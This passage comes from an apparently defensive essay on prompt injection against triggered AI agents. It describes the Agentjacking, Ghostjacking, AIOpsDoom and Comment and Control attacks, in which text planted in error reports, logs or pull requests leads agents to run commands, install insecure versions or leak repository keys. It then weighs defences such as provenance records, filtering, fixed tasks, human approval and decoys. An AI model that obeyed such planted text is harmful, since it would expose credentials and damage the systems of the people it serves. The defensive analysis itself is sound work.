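Accounts disagree more seriously about what the 85% success rate covers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports it for tests across three coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports it for Claude Code alone. Pinggy, a software vendor, applies it to agents whose instructions told them to distrust outside data. Neither The Next Web nor Callahan gives the number of attempts. The figure supports the claim that the attack often works, but it's too vague to compare with AIOpsDoom's 90%.

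Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker can avoid such a filter by changing the wording. Sentry has a point, because it can't distinguish an invented browser error from a real one, but it could still mark which parts of a report came from the reporter before passing them to an agent. Tenet blames the way agents handle data from their tools more than any single product. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

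A developer started the agent in Tenet's scenario, so no trigger was involved. But a company can also let Sentry's alerts start an agent automatically. A stranger's false report could then cause a genuine alert that starts the agent. Looking the alert up in Sentry, as the gateway does with the shop's monitors, would only confirm it, since the false report is in Sentry's records.

### Blocked requests and pull requests

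Tenet extended the idea in August 2026 with Ghostjacking, which it presented at the DEF CON security conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that a firewall can block a malicious request and still pass on the attacker's text, because its log records the request word for word. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes the next step, in which an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests and the agent mistakes the planted text for a real finding.

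Tenet demonstrated the attack with agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. SC Media reports that the agents could make harmful changes or run malware. All the reported attacks were laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*.

In the Comment and Control attack, which security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026, a repository event can start the agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong helped him. They tested three agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs for a repository: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

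ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the opening of Guan's post. An outsider writes a pull request or an issue, the agent reads it as part of its job, and the text causes the agent to reveal the repository's access keys. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker doesn't need a server to receive the keys, because GitHub carries both the text and the stolen keys. A list of permitted internet addresses would therefore do little good, since the job needs to reach GitHub.

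Guan's results show that the attack is possible with each of the three agents, but not how often it succeeds.

The demonstrations differ in how the agent started:

| Demonstration | What started the agent | Where the attacker's text was |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsDoom, main test | An alert that the attack set off | Logs and other telemetry |
| AIOpsDoom, scheduled test | A timer | Logs and other telemetry |
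| Agentjacking | A developer's request | An error report |
| Ghostjacking | A user's request | A log or alert |
| Comment and Control | A repository event | A pull request, issue or comment |

Only the main AIOpsDoom test and Comment and Control show how an outsider can both start an agent and take it over. The others are still relevant because an agent that starts automatically may read the same error reports and logs.

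### Recording who could have written each field

The receiver can't ask visitors about their intentions, but it can keep a record of who was able to write each part of a trigger. For an alert about the shop's website, the record might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Who could have written or influenced it |
|---|---|
| Name of the monitor | The shop |
| The words "Error rate too high" | The shop, which wrote this fixed text in advance |
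| Number of errors | The monitor counts them, but any visitor can raise the number |
| Requested address and browser name | Any visitor |

The gateway can then apply rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, it can prevent visitor-written fields from determining which resources the agent examines, or start the agent with fewer permissions when the trigger contains such a field. For GitHub events, filters on the author or on a maintainer's label use the same kind of information.

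The record has to stay with the text when software copies it. Suppose the shop's website agent writes a ticket that quotes a log line, and the ticket starts a second agent. The shop's agent wrote the ticket, but a stranger wrote the quoted line. If a summary combines text from several people, the safe rule is to give it the trust level of the least trusted person.

Recording the origin of an error count doesn't stop an attacker from raising it. The number can't contain instructions, but by raising it the attacker can still choose the subject of the agent's work.

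### Labelling text as untrusted

Claude Code's wrapper, which marks a trigger's text as untrusted data, is a simple use of such a record. It adds almost no overhead and may help against text that contains overt instructions. There are three reasons not to rely on it.

Models don't always follow such warnings. Callahan quotes Tenet as reporting that agents ran the planted command even when given detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data. This is only indirect evidence about Claude Code's wrapper, because Tenet tested instructions in system prompts and skills, which are reusable guides for an agent. But the result makes it hard to treat a label as a security boundary.

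The wrapper also covers only the text that arrives with the trigger. In the AIOpsDoom run that Pasquini and colleagues describe step by step, the agent first looked at several measurements and read the attacker's text only in its fifth action, when it fetched the web server's logs. A label on the alert would not have covered that text, so the tool that fetches logs would have to add its own.

Finally, warning an agent not to follow instructions in outside text doesn't protect it from false claims. AIOpsDoom's text looked like a diagnosis with a suggested repair, and finding a diagnosis is the agent's job. An agent could obey the warning and still believe the server needs an older version of its software. A better instruction would be to treat outside text as a claim that needs independent evidence, though I know of no test showing how well models would follow it.

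### Removing free text

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the text altogether. Before the agent is deployed, their filter, AIOpsShield, attacks the application with a harmless marker string and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider can write to any field that contains the marker. A language model then produces a template for each kind of entry, and the researchers recommend that a person check them.

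When the agent later requests logs, the filter replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. The original log stays unchanged for human engineers.

The filter needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This is the strongest result of any defence here, but the researchers designed both the attack and the filter, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter. An outsider could still get text through a field that the set-up missed. A new software release may add such a field, so the company should repeat the set-up after every release.

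The filter hardly affected the agent's ordinary work in tests. The agent attempted 12 tasks three times each, and succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 of 36 without it. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and an engineer can find either without knowing what a visitor typed. If the shop's checkout failed for every customer with an apostrophe in their name, the filter would hide the clue by replacing "O'Brien" and "O'Neill" with "User#12" and "User#13". The filter could keep harmless properties of the text, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

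Removing text works much less well for support tickets and pull requests, because the text is the main thing the agent has to read, and it can't review code the filter has removed.

The filter also doesn't stop an attacker from triggering alerts. A hundred requests for missing pages still set off the alarm and start the agent, whatever text they contain.

### Fixed tasks for each trigger

The shop can limit an attacker's choice of subject by writing a fixed task for each type of trigger. When the website's error alarm goes off, for example, the agent could always examine the same five measurements, the latest software release and the last 30 minutes of server logs. The gateway would choose the task based on the type of alarm and ignore any suggestions in the payload.

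The attacker can then choose only among existing tasks. If the shop has written ten tasks and outsiders can set off the alarms for four of them, the attacker can choose only those four. They can still choose when those tasks start and keep the agent busy.

A fixed task is less useful for unexpected faults. The agent could end by listing what it couldn't explain. An engineer could then start a broader investigation, as with a search that crosses into another domain.

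Giving an agent a fixed task doesn't by itself prevent a takeover. Claude Code Security Review only looks for security problems in proposed code, but to do that it has to read text written by outsiders, and in Guan's test it had access to secret keys while it did so. An agent with a fixed task also needs narrow permissions. If it reviews code from outsiders, it shouldn't have access to keys they would want. Narrow permissions would also have limited the damage in GitLost.

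### Human approval

IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) relays its security experts' advice to keep agents that read logs and alerts read-only, and to require a person's approval for high-impact infrastructure changes. Approval is a good defence when the person can see that the proposed action is wrong, but AIOpsDoom's creators chose repairs that wouldn't look wrong, so that the attack would work on companies where an engineer makes the final decision.

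The agent can even make a false repair more convincing. In one run, it looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the attacker's explanation. An engineer who checked the version would have found that it was correct. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test whether engineers would approve such repairs, so their 90% measures only how often the agent fell for the attack.

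An engineer could make a better decision if the request for approval also showed where the idea came from:

> The proposed repair is to install an older version of the database. The evidence is one log entry, and the explanation appears only in a field that any visitor can write to.

Ordinary software can also reject some repairs before anyone has to judge them. The shop could allow installations only from approved sources, forbid versions with known security holes and block changes that turn off encryption. These rules would cover the kinds of harmful repair in the AIOpsDoom tests, and they would work even at night, when the engineer is tired.

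Tenet has published free settings for Claude Code and Cursor. According to Forkast, they block network connections by default, require approval before any command, and keep commands from reading folders that hold credentials. The settings reduce the damage from prompt injection but don't eliminate it, and they don't cover other agents.

A person should also approve text before the agent posts it where outsiders can read it, at least when the run has handled private data. If a person approves only software changes, the agent may already have published a secret in a comment, as in Comment and Control.

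Requiring an engineer to approve repairs doesn't stop an attacker from choosing what the agent works on. By the time the engineer sees a proposed repair, the agent has already used its run on the attacker's errors, and the engineer now has to spend time on them too.

### Decoys

A decoy is a resource that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, such as a database of invented card numbers called "card-archive". Customers never see it and employees have no reason to open it, so an attempt to read it is a strong sign of an intruder. If the shop starts an agent when someone tries to read the decoy, outsiders will find that trigger harder to set off than a website alarm, because they first have to get into the internal network.

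The decoy changes what an attacker gains by causing the trigger. An attacker who makes the website fail can hide among honest customers and typing errors, but one who opens "card-archive" draws attention to the account or machine they used. The shop can give this type of trigger the fixed task of finding out who opened the decoy and what else they touched.

An intruder who recognises the decoy can still use it as a diversion. They could open it from a machine they no longer need while copying real card numbers from another. The shop should reserve a separate investigation slot for decoys, so that decoy alerts and a flood of website errors can't crowd each other out. The intruder may also be able to insert text into the decoy's logs, for example through the name of a file they request, so the agent needs the same protection from that text as from any other.

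Decoys produce false alarms if the shop's own software touches them. A backup program may copy the false database, and an agent may open it while investigating a fault. The shop can set the alarm to ignore the backup program's account, but it shouldn't simply do the same for its agents. If the website agent tries to read "card-archive" while investigating missing product pages, it has either searched too widely or is following instructions in somebody's text. Either way, the shop should stop the run and have a person check what the agent read just before.
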